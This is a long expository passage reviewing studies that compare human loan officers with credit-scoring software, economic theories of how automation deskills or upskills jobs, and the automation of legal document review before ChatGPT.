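In *Why Hire Loan Officers?* (2014), Wang studied a Chinese lender that made unsecured cash loans to households and small firms. Its officers saw each applicant's whole file, including references, notes, photographs and a credit score, and chose how much to lend at a fixed interest rate, most often 48% a year. Wang compared the officers' profits on about 32,000 borrowers from 2010 to 2013 with what an algorithm would have earned using only the hard information. For each loan, the average officer earned the lender just over $35 more than the algorithm and cost about $11.

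The algorithm had a large advantage because it used more than 700 facts about each borrower, including age, gender and ethnicity, and Wang fitted it to the same repayments it was supposed to predict. Wang argued that an algorithm built when the loans were made would have done worse. That is probably right for algorithms of the same kind, though a more flexible one might have found patterns that this one missed. The algorithm's profits are also an estimate, since nobody lent the amounts it would have chosen.

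The officers were also inconsistent with one another. The lender assigned applications to them at random, yet some approved larger loans than others at every level of credit quality, and some officers' loans earned less than the algorithm's would have.

Liu (2022) studied more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender and found that a machine-learning model did better than the loan officers, even though the officers could telephone borrowers for soft information. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts than the model did, gave too much weight to the most striking ones and tended to combine facts in simple ways. This result is compatible with Wang's if officers are good at finding things out but poor at weighing them, because Wang's officers had a credit score in which much of the information was already weighed.

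Knowing a borrower can also make lending worse. From about 2007, Indian banks could look up a credit score for 15 to 30 US cents, less than 0.04% of the average loan. Mishra, Prabhala and Rajan (2022) found in *The Relationship Dilemma* that state-owned banks and private banks founded since the 1990s each looked up the scores of at least 95% of new customers. When lending to customers who had borrowed from them before, the state banks checked the score for only 23.4% of loans in 2015, compared with 71.9% at the newer private banks.

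At the newer private banks, repeat borrowers fell behind less often than new borrowers with the same score, as one would expect if an officer who has dealt with someone for years can predict repayment better than a score alone. At the state banks, repeat borrowers fell behind more often than new ones in every score category. Mishra and colleagues estimate that using the scores would have more than halved the delinquency rate among the state banks' repeat borrowers, though this depends on assumptions about how the banks would have used the scores.

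Older private banks behaved the same way as state-owned ones, so state ownership does not explain the pattern. Both kinds of bank had built their rural networks when records were scarce and giving officers discretion made sense, as Stein's theory implies. Records later became available, but the officers kept their discretion, and they were least likely to check the customers they had known longest. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, officers preferred not to look up a score because it would limit their freedom to favour old customers. Their motive may have been loyalty or patronage, but the bank bore the cost either way.

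### Two million car-loan applications

The largest direct test took place in American car lending, where the dealer usually sends a buyer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders introduced an automated system and randomly assigned each application to it or to a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers produced some 140,000 loans.

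Human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and automated loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software charged interest rates 0.44 points higher, and its loans were 1.6 points less likely to default. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The software did better on the risky and complex loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict, where defenders of human judgement would have expected people to do best.

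Incentives explain part of the difference. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters made an unusually large share of the loans just under that limit. These loans went to riskier borrowers at lower rates, which made the lender's bid more likely to win. Among loans just under the limit, Jansen and colleagues found that the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points (38%) lower for automated loans than for human-underwritten ones.

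Indarte (2021), who discussed an early version of the study, noted that underwriters received an average of $41 per contract plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. Complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, and if so, the software's advantage on them may be further evidence of the effect of pay rather than of underwriters' ability. A lender could then try changing its underwriters' pay before replacing them. Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants, to check that the assignment was random, and doubted that the result would carry over to small-business loans, where soft information matters more. A car lender's underwriter deals with the dealer and rarely or never meets the borrower, so the underwriter has little other information when the borrower's credit record is thin.

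### When the past stops being a guide

In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared human and automated underwriting of American car loans before and after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Many lenders automate more of their decisions above certain FICO scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are much alike, so a difference in their defaults probably comes from the method of underwriting. Defaults did not differ significantly before the pandemic, but once it began, defaults on automated loans rose compared with those on loans that people had approved.

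The models had learned from years without such a shock. Underwriters responded by making smaller, shorter loans. They could also anticipate layoffs in the worst-hit industries and discount credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. Khoei measured defaults rather than profits, so the result does not prove that underwriters made more money. Cautious lending reduces defaults even when it turns away good customers. A separate comparison between lenders suggests that the gap was widest among borrowers with low incomes and low scores, but fully automated lenders may differ from others in many ways.

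During the pandemic, lenders that used both scoring models and underwriters sent more applications to the underwriters, which a lender with no underwriters left could not have done. The increase was modest because the underwriters had little time to spare and hiring was slow.

### Racial gaps

Discretion also affects who gets a loan. During the pandemic, the American government's $806 billion Paycheck Protection Program lent to small businesses through private lenders. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders only had to decide which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. These firms were least likely to get a loan from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement had the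 most influence, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021). When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose.

Howell and colleagues give three reasons: automation made smaller loans practical, let banks serve more distant firms, and took some decisions away from people who might be biased. Because of the guarantee, lenders could not justify the gap by saying that Black-owned firms were riskier, but it also means that the study tested automated processing and not scoring. Indarte, citing research on algorithmic lending, pointed out that scoring can still widen racial gaps.

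### Officers who can overrule a model

Many lenders now have a model make a recommendation and a person make the decision. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company that provides machine-generated credit scores to firms that sell goods on credit. They gave half of these lenders, chosen at random, a slider for adjusting the score. Lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more than those without it. The gain was largest for privately owned customers without social media accounts, about whom the model probably had little data.

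*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. People made its lending decisions until 2020, software alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have made them after seeing the software's recommendation. The company reintroduced human decisions because regulators had capped interest rates. The model could no longer recommend rates high enough to cover the risk of many borrowers, and it rejected so many that the business stopped growing. The new officers were not the ones who had made the decisions before 2021.

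The officer reads the software's report, talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then decides. In 2024 the officers approved an average of 162,000 yuan (about $22,000) at 14.5% interest, while the model recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved.

On average, the officers added nothing. Their loans earned 13,153 yuan each, against an estimated 13,377 on the model's terms. They did better than the model on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained. Their contribution varied with the circumstances:

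| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution, as % of the loan |
| --- | --- |
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.9 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer came from the borrower's home town | −1.1 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.7 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 |
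| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Last half-hour before dinner | −0.4 |

In July 2024 the company began judging officers on defaults as well as the number of loans they approved. After that, soft information added more to profits, and home-town ties and Friday afternoons no longer had a measurable effect. But complex cases and tiredness did more damage than before, perhaps because the officers were trying harder.

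The average is less reliable than the comparisons in the table. Chen and colleagues estimated the model's profit by applying its recommended terms to what the borrower repaid. That estimate therefore includes profits and losses on the 61% of loans that the model would have refused. The researchers also had no data on the applicants whom officers turned down. These errors probably do not depend on whether it was Friday or where the officer grew up, so they should affect the comparisons less.

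How a lender asks officers to use the model may matter too. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations than when they simply accepted them.

### Is a person with a model better than either alone?

A full test would need three groups of similar applicants, one assessed by people, one by a model, and one by people using a model. None of these studies had all three. The Zhejiang company used all three arrangements, but in different years, with different staff and under different interest rate rules.

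| Study | What it compared | Which did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paravisini and Schoar | Committee with a score and committee without one | Committee with a score |
| Wang | Officer with a score and algorithm using hard information | Officer |
| Liu | Officer and machine-learning model | Model |
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriter and automated system | Automated system |
| Khoei | Underwriter and automated system | About equal before the pandemic, then underwriter |
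| Costello and colleagues | Lender who could adjust the score and lender who could not | Lender who could adjust it |
| Chen and colleagues | Officer with a model and the model's own terms | About equal |

Loan officers with a score do better than those without one, judging by BancaMia and the Indian banks. It is much less certain that people improve on a good model. The officers in Wang's study did, and so did the lenders with the slider, but the Zhejiang officers did not on average. The car lender's underwriters presumably had credit scores too, and they still did worse than the software.

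Loan officers seem to add value when they can learn something missing from the model's data, such as a family's willingness to help, or when conditions have changed since those data were collected. A thin credit record gives them an advantage only if they can fill in the gaps by talking to someone. Their contribution falls when their pay depends on approving loans, when they know the borrower socially, and when they have to weigh many facts at once. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, measures of complexity and tiredness accounted for more than three times as much of the explained variation in officers' contributions as soft information did.

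These studies provide little evidence about large loans, since most of the loans they cover were small. But cost alone would keep people involved in larger ones. If an officer learns of family support in a half-hour conversation, and this adds 0.9% of the loan to profit, the conversation is worth nearly $200 on a $22,000 loan but only about $13 on a $1,500 loan, which might not cover the officer's time.

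### Language models in the credit file

The Zhejiang lender's system uses more than 20,000 variables, drawn from sources including the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and records of personal spending. It analyses some of this material with large language models and image recognition. Its underlying methods are machine-learning techniques such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The software then writes a due-diligence report for the officer to read before the interview. It therefore does most of the work of gathering and summarising the file, leaving the officer to conduct the interview and make the decision. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the language models contributed.

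Language models can also use information that older scorecards had to leave out because it came as text. One officer noted that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, which a language model could learn from the court papers. Another reported that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest, which someone had to ask to find out.

Such things remain soft information in Stein's sense even when written down, because head office still cannot check them. The officer's note about the son is only as reliable as the officer, and an officer who wants to approve a loan to someone from home can write that the family is supportive.

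## Why automation lowers the skill of some jobs and raises that of others

Software took over work from both credit clerks and loan officers. Most of the clerks' jobs disappeared, while American loan officers still earn about 50% more than the typical worker. Sociologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about why the same technology lowers the skill of one job and raises that of another. Each of their explanations fits part of what happened in banking.

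### The debate after Braverman

In the early 1970s, American policymakers worried that workers were becoming educated faster than jobs were becoming complex. Braverman made the more alarming argument that most jobs were losing skill. In the 1980s, many sociologists came to agree instead with Daniel Bell, who had forecast an information society with a growing share of highly skilled jobs. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticised the theory, evidence and methods of Braverman and his followers, especially their claims about the computerisation of clerical work.

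Some writers took a middle position, polarisation. They thought that new technology deskilled some groups of workers while others, such as technicians, gained skill.

Both sides could have found support in banking. British branch managers lost their discretion to head office, much as Braverman would have expected, while the people who built the scorecards needed more formal training than any branch manager did. Polarisation describes both outcomes, but nobody could have used it in 1980 to predict that branch managers would lose out and credit analysts would not.

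### Computers and educated workers

Economists approached the question by studying wages. In the 1980s, the number of American graduates grew, yet their pay rose relative to everyone else's. A larger supply of workers normally lowers their pay, so employers' demand for graduates must have grown faster than the supply. Industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Many economists concluded that computers raised demand for educated workers relative to others, an effect they named skill-biased technical change.

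This broadly fits banking, since Cabot Bank began to recruit graduates once it had reorganised its exceptions department. But the theory sorts workers by schooling, which is a poor guide to the British branch managers, most of whom had left school at 16 yet did highly skilled work. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) repeats a broader objection, that the phrase merely labels the link between computers and graduates without explaining what computers do that makes educated workers more valuable.

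### Routine and nonroutine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane explained these opposite effects by looking at tasks. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Computers are good at such tasks because they carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly, as Jacquard's loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from punched cards. But as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell," and programmers cannot write instructions for the many tasks whose rules nobody can state.

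In their model, computers replace people at routine tasks and make nonroutine work more valuable, because production needs both kinds of work. Output is (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β, where *R* is routine labour, *C* is computing, *N* is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work contributes to output. Since *R* and *C* are interchangeable, no employer will pay a person more for routine work than it costs to have a computer do it. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves pay per unit of routine work and doubles pay per unit of nonroutine work.

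They tested this by combining official American job descriptions with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. The 1960s, before computers were widespread, showed little of this pattern. The decline occurred at every level of education, so a growing supply of graduates could not explain it. They estimate that the shift between tasks explains 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated labour from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, such as loan officer.

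Autor and colleagues also pointed out that a computer can replace people without doing everything they did. Cash machines took over many of the bank teller's functions, although they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation. Similarly, a scorecard can decide a loan application without interviewing anybody.

The model is less successful at explaining mortgage underwriting, which was a nonroutine task in 1990. Programs that copied underwriters' reasoning failed, consistent with the model, but statisticians automated the decision using repayment records. Software can therefore take over a judgement that nobody can put into words if there are enough records of how past cases turned out.

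Employment shrank in occupations with a lot of routine work, but wages in them did not consistently fall. This was a puzzle because both should have fallen if computers had simply reduced demand for these workers.

### Expert tasks and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains these opposite effects by looking at which tasks software removes, as well as how many. A task is expert if it needs more skill than the rest of the job, and inexpert if it needs less. The same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. For example, checking stock against a written specification may be among an inventory clerk's harder tasks, but an engineer would find it easy.

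They assume that expertise is ranked, so a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse. They also assume that each job is a bundle of tasks, and that whoever holds it must do every task that software does not. For example, most professionals keep their own travel receipts, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

If software takes the expert tasks, people who could not have done the job before can now apply for it. Employment rises and pay falls relative to other occupations. If software takes the inexpert tasks, the workers spend more of their time on the difficult part. They produce more, and fewer people are qualified to compete with them. Autor and Thompson (2026) set out the two cases in lecture slides, also titled *Expertise*, for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

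| | Software takes expert tasks | Software takes inexpert tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Skill the job requires | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Steady or falls |
| Pay | Steady or falls | Rises |

In the formal model, rising pay during automation is no evidence that a skill is safe. Expertise runs from 0 to 1, and software takes over the easiest expert tasks first. Suppose an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6. As software advances from 0.3 to 0.5, it does more of the job, and pay rises because nobody with expertise below 0.6 can do what remains. When software reaches 0.6, it can do the last task that kept other people out. Anyone can then do the remaining work, so newcomers arrive and pay drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work.

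### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

Autor and Thompson measured the expertise of 303 American occupations from the wording of official job descriptions. Specialists develop short words for things they discuss often but other people rarely mention, so a rare word that belongs to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics, suggests an expert task. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing of all kinds, so it doesn't suggest expertise. Autor and Thompson scored each word using a guide to word frequencies based on 60,000 samples of text, in which "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer than "color". A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

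This method's raw scores treated "mop" as an expert word, so Autor and Thompson adjusted them using a list of words that schoolchildren know. Managers probably score too low because their job descriptions are vague. Still, the scores predict pay well. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 36% more, and much of the difference remained after accounting for education.

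Software compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had changed. It turned sentences into coordinates, so that those with similar meanings lay close together. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. About two-thirds of the removed tasks were routine, compared with a sixth of the added ones.

### What happened from 1980 to 2018

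Pay and employment moved in opposite directions when an occupation's expertise changed, as the model predicts. When changes in tasks raised an occupation's expertise by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of about 5% over a decade. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3% higher pay and 14% more employment.

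Automation lowered the skill needed by inventory clerks and raised the skill needed by accounting clerks, although both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. For inventory clerks, that routine work was the expert part of the job, and what remained was counting and stocking. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed specialised knowledge.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
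| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |

Factors other than automation also affected these occupations. The growth of large warehouses probably created many of the new inventory jobs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became.

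The evidence for the whole economy is stronger on pay than on employment. To test whether automation caused the changes in each, researchers calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, then compared this with what happened. The calculation predicted changes in pay, but it predicted changes in employment only when they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They also had to leave out bank tellers, because all of the tellers' 1977 tasks counted as routine and there would have been no remaining tasks to measure. They describe their results as illustrative rather than definitive.

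### The loan officer and the credit clerk

British bank branch managers are the clearest case of workers losing an expert task. Once they no longer handled business lending, clerks could do the rest of the job, and the banks opened it to them. The model also predicts that more people should have ended up as branch managers, but the banks were closing branches at the time.

Automated underwriting took over the assessment of ordinary loans from American loan officers. If nothing else had changed, their pay should have fallen towards that of clerks. But finding borrowers and guiding them through the process became more important, and employers pay well for that. In the model, adding an expert task raises pay just as removing one lowers it, so the two changes may have offset each other. This is weak support for the model, because one could explain any change in pay afterwards by deciding that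 finding and guiding borrowers takes more or less expertise.

Credit analysts, whose pay rose somewhat while their numbers held steady, fit the case in which software takes the inexpert tasks reasonably well.

Credit clerks do not fit either column of the table. Their numbers collapsed, yet their pay did no better than that of the typical occupation, probably because software took over nearly everything they did. Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation keeps some tasks that software cannot do, but a job of looking up records and applying scores had very few. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes research that compared patents with job tasks over more than a century and found a similar pattern. Since 1910, greater exposure to new technology has generally slowed a job's employment growth. When the technology affected only a few of a job's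 tasks, employment grew faster, because workers could concentrate on the rest.

### What the expertise model leaves out

The model takes each job's bundle of tasks as given, so it leaves out the case Babbage described, in which a manufacturer saves money by splitting the bundle and giving the easy parts to cheaper workers. Midland Bank apparently did something similar when it moved business lending to an area office before any scorecard could make the decisions.

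The model also cannot explain why the same technology produced narrow jobs downstairs at Cabot Bank and broad ones upstairs. According to Autor and colleagues, the managers downstairs had followed a standard template that the equipment vendor recommended. To predict how the jobs would change, an economist would have needed to know what the managers wanted as well as what the software could do.

Ranking everybody on a single scale of skill is another simplification. A loan officer who is excellent with figures may be poor with customers, and software that handles the figures will hurt that officer and help a colleague with the opposite strengths. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) built a model in which workers have a separate level of skill for each kind of task. They estimated these skills from the job histories and wages of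 Americans in a long-running survey. If a person has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code. Once their coding skill is estimated, their wage as an economist indicates how well they write.

Freund and Mann used the model to simulate what happens when language models take over information processing. In the simulation, office workers who had chosen their jobs because they were good with records left and earned less. Those who were better with customers stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who had avoided these jobs because they were bad at the paperwork. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, but largely because different people now held the jobs. These results are simulated, not observed, but they show how an occupation's average pay could rise while many of the people who used to work in it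 earn less.

### How demand changes the number of jobs

Autor and Thompson assume that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to increase its share of the economy. Whether customers do depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose software cuts the hours needed for each case by 30% and the price also falls by 30%. The number of cases is then multiplied by 0.7^(−*e*). Each case takes 0.7 times as long, so total hours are multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7^(−*e*), or 0.7^(1−*e*).

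| Elasticity, *e* | Number of cases | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | No change |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

The calculation assumes that customers get the full benefit. If the price falls by only 15%, total hours fall by 11% even at an elasticity of 1.5, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep everyone employed.

Assessing an application accounts for only a small part of what a borrower pays, so automating it does little to lower the price of a loan. Suppose a borrower pays $2,000 in interest and the lender spends $100 of it on assessment. Cutting that work by 30% saves $30, or 1.5% of the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the number of loans rises by about 2%, and the hours spent on assessment still fall by 28%. When scoring did increase lending, it was probably more because lenders could approve more people, reach distant customers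 and match the interest rate to the risk than because assessment cost less.

Total hours also don't show who works them. The hypothetical bank that split its loan files and added a scorecard would need fifty times as many files to keep all its experts busy. If it had no other costs and passed on the whole saving, cutting its price from $400 to $168 a file, demand would need a price elasticity of about 4.5 to grow that much.

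### Routine cases below, exceptions above

The economist Luis Garicano argued that it is wasteful for a firm to train everybody to handle every problem, because most problems are common and a few are rare. The firm does better to teach most of its staff the common problems and have them pass the rest to a specialist. This arrangement is called a knowledge hierarchy, and Autor and Thompson took their ranking of expertise from the same line of research.

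Suppose each clerk in a bank handles 20 applications a week, settles 16, and passes four to a specialist, who spends two hours on each. A specialist who works 40 hours a week can support five clerks, so a bank with 100 clerks needs 20 specialists. The bank then introduces a scorecard that lets each clerk settle 19 of the 20. Now it needs only five specialists, or ten if the remaining cases are harder and take four hours each. The bank has fewer specialists, but each one's knowledge affects far more loans, so it can afford to pay them more.

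Faster communication also changes how a bank divides work between clerks and specialists. If electronic files let a specialist deal with a referral in one hour instead of two, referring cases becomes cheaper than training clerks to handle them. The bank can then hire clerks who know less and have them refer more cases.

Banks seem to have moved some lending decisions up the hierarchy and others down. British banks moved decisions on business loans up to area offices, while junior staff used scorecards to decide on small personal loans. At BancaMia in Colombia, seeing a credit score halved the number of applications that branch committees sent up to regional managers. According to Autor and Thompson, recent versions of Garicano's theory imply that the same technology can help more knowledgeable workers while lowering the pay of less knowledgeable ones.

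The arrangement works only if the specialists handle the exceptions better than the software would. At the large American car lender, the underwriters did worst relative to the software on the risky and complex loans that would go to them in a knowledge hierarchy.

### Christensen's account of scoring

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, tried to explain why whole banks moved towards complicated work. In his theory of disruptive innovation, a newcomer starts with a cheap, fairly poor product for customers the established firms do not much want. As the product improves, the newcomer moves on to better customers, and the established firms retreat to the most profitable ones. Each retreat is sensible because they give up their least profitable business.

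Christensen applied this to banks in an interview with the website Big Think in 2009. In the 1970s, a loan officer had questioned him at length before giving him a credit card with a $375 limit. Lenders later began using credit scoring for store cards, then for larger loans as it became more accurate. Companies such as Capital One, MBNA and GE Capital used it to take business from the big commercial banks. The banks merged with one another and turned to wealthy clients and large corporations, where algorithms could not yet make the lending decisions.

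He was right about the order in which scoring spread, and it makes sense that a bank would keep its experts for clients whom software could not assess. His account of newcomers and established banks is less convincing. Capital One and MBNA both began as the credit card businesses of commercial banks. Large banks adopted small-business scoring quickly, and Wells Fargo used it to expand rather than retreat, winning customers far from its branches. Congress also removed most of the limits on banking across state lines in 1994, which gave banks a reason to merge whether or not they were losing card customers.

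Scoring sometimes outperformed the method it replaced from the start. In Freddie Mac's test, the 1995 version of its software predicted which mortgages would go bad far better than experienced underwriters did.

Other critics have questioned the whole theory. The historian Jill Lepore argued in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that Christensen had picked cases that suited it and stopped following them at convenient moments. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the examples Christensen and a co-author had used, and found that only a small minority fitted all the main elements of the theory.

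His account also does not separate large loans from complex ones. Cost alone could explain why people kept handling large corporate loans, even if software could have assessed the borrowers just as well. That reason does not apply to small complex loans, and lenders have automated many of them.

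## How legal work was divided and automated before ChatGPT, 1990s to 2022

Law firms were dividing up legal work and giving parts of it to lower-paid workers long before language models could draft a contract. The best-documented example is document review, which means reading large sets of documents to find those that matter to a lawsuit or a deal. American litigation requires a great deal of it because each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute. As companies moved to email from the 1990s, a single case could involve millions of documents.

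### From associates to contract lawyers

Law firms used to give this reading to junior associates, who were newly qualified salaried lawyers, and bill clients by the hour for it. Clients grew less willing to pay. The chemicals company DuPont cut its outside law firms from several hundred to 42. According to ABA Journal's *Corner Office*, it also began to discuss temporary lawyers at the start of a case, before a firm could assign many associates. By 2011, a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to let first- or second-year lawyers work on their cases (Remus and Levy, 2017).

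Much of the work went to contract lawyers, whom agencies supplied for one project at a time. According to Brooks's *Basically Interchangeable* (2011), the agencies began in the 1980s as a handful of one-person businesses in New York and Washington and grew into an industry worth $1.5 billion a year. Document review usually paid $30 to $40 an hour, though some contract work paid as little as $15. ABA Journal's *Uncertainty and Stigma Plague Growing Legions of Contract Lawyers* describes jobs with little chance of promotion, where supervisors limited breaks and monitored speed. Brooks himself worked as a temporary lawyer for four years and interviewed twenty colleagues, according to Weise's review of his book, *Are Most New Lawyers Doomed To Become Temps?* (2012).

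Clients also sent review to outsourcing firms, some of them abroad. These changes followed Babbage's principle and required no new software. Clients had been paying associates' rates for work that lower-paid people could do.

### How the software learns

Lawyers first tried to reduce the number of documents they had to read by using keyword searches, but these missed relevant documents because people describe the same thing in different words. In a lawsuit over a San Francisco Bay Area train that failed to stop at the end of the line, one side's documents mentioned "the unfortunate incident" and the other's an "accident" or a "disaster". Blair and Maron reported in 1985 that the searchers in this case thought they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents but had found only about a fifth.

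Technology-assisted review replaces the keywords with a statistical model. Lawyers who know the case read a sample, perhaps one or two thousand documents, and mark each one relevant or not. The software estimates how much each feature of a document, such as how often a certain word or phrase occurs, raises or lowers the chance that the lawyers would call the document relevant. It then scores the unread documents. The lawyers check and correct some of the results, and the software updates its estimates. In the method that Remus and Levy considered most effective, lawyers keep reading the highest-scoring documents and feeding their decisions back into the model until the top of the list contains nothing relevant.

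Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it picks out that really are relevant. Suppose 500 documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant, and the lawyers can choose the score above which they will read a document:

| Cut-off score | Documents picked out | Relevant ones among them | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
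| 70 | 260 | 250 | 50% | 96% |
| 50 | 600 | 400 | 80% | 67% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 470 | 94% | 39% |

A lower cut-off finds more of the relevant documents (higher recall) but gives the lawyers more irrelevant ones to read (lower precision). Lawyers usually care more about recall, because a court may penalise a party that fails to hand over evidence, whereas low precision mostly costs money.

### Tests against human reviewers

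Many lawyers assumed that having a person read every document was the most reliable way to review them. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, tested this assumption on documents from Verizon's takeover of the telephone company MCI. To answer a request from the Justice Department, 225 lawyers had reviewed 1.6 million documents in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document.

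About two years later, two teams of five professional reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. Two companies also ran their software on almost the whole collection. The teams agreed with the original lawyers on 76% and 72% of documents, and the software agreed with them on 83% and 84%.

These percentages are a poor measure of quality because the original lawyers had marked only about 10% of the sample relevant, so a program that marked everything irrelevant would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. Recall and precision are more useful. Measured against the original review, the two systems had recall of 46% and 53%, about the same as the teams' 49% and 54%. Their precision was higher, at 27% and 29% compared with 20% and 18%. But the original review was unreliable, and one system had learned partly from the rereading teams' decisions,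 after a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that software was better than people, though it is decent evidence that software was no worse.

Grossman and Cormack (2011) made a stronger claim in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They used a government-sponsored exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Law students and professional reviewers assessed samples for the same requests, and a senior lawyer ruled on the decisions the teams disputed.

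| Subject of the request | Recall, reviewers | Recall, software-assisted | Precision, reviewers | Precision, software-assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepaid commodity deals | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| Destroying documents | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
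| Average | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

The reviewers did as well as the software only on the football request, perhaps because anybody can recognise an email about football. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of these to be plain mistakes, such as passing over an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m., and only 4% to be arguable.

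The software-assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. The University of Waterloo team spent about 30 hours on each request. Volunteers in the previous year's exercise had read 21.5 documents an hour. At that rate, reading the whole collection once would take nearly 39,000 hours.

Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they thought these most likely to show that software could outperform human reviewers, and Cormack's own team produced four of the five results. The average gain in precision was statistically significant, but the gain in recall was not. The comparison therefore shows what skilled people could do with good software, and an ordinary law firm may have done much worse. The exercise's official report, quoted by the trade blog eDiscovery Daily, also concluded that several participants between 2008 and 2011 had reached recall about as high as anyone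 could reasonably measure, while reading only a fraction of the documents.

### The first court approval

Many lawyers were waiting for a judge to accept the method. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, did so in February 2012, in a sex discrimination case against the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL. The two sides had agreed to use software but disagreed about how to use it (Peck, 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*).

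MSL estimated that review would cost $5 a document, so reading all of its roughly three million emails would have cost $15 million. It proposed to review only the 40,000 with the highest scores, for $200,000. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would exclude. He accepted the rest of MSL's plan, in which senior lawyers would train the software in seven rounds and then check a random sample of 2,399 documents it had rejected. He told the parties that the software should be much better than the alternatives at far lower cost, but did not have to be perfect.

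Under this plan, lawyers would read at least 12,300 documents to train and check the software. That is 0.4% of three million documents but would be 41% of a collection of 30,000, so the method is worthwhile only in large cases. Outsourcing Law (2012) called the ruling bad news for outsourcing firms that had hoped for big, labour-intensive reviews.

### How far this resembles credit scoring

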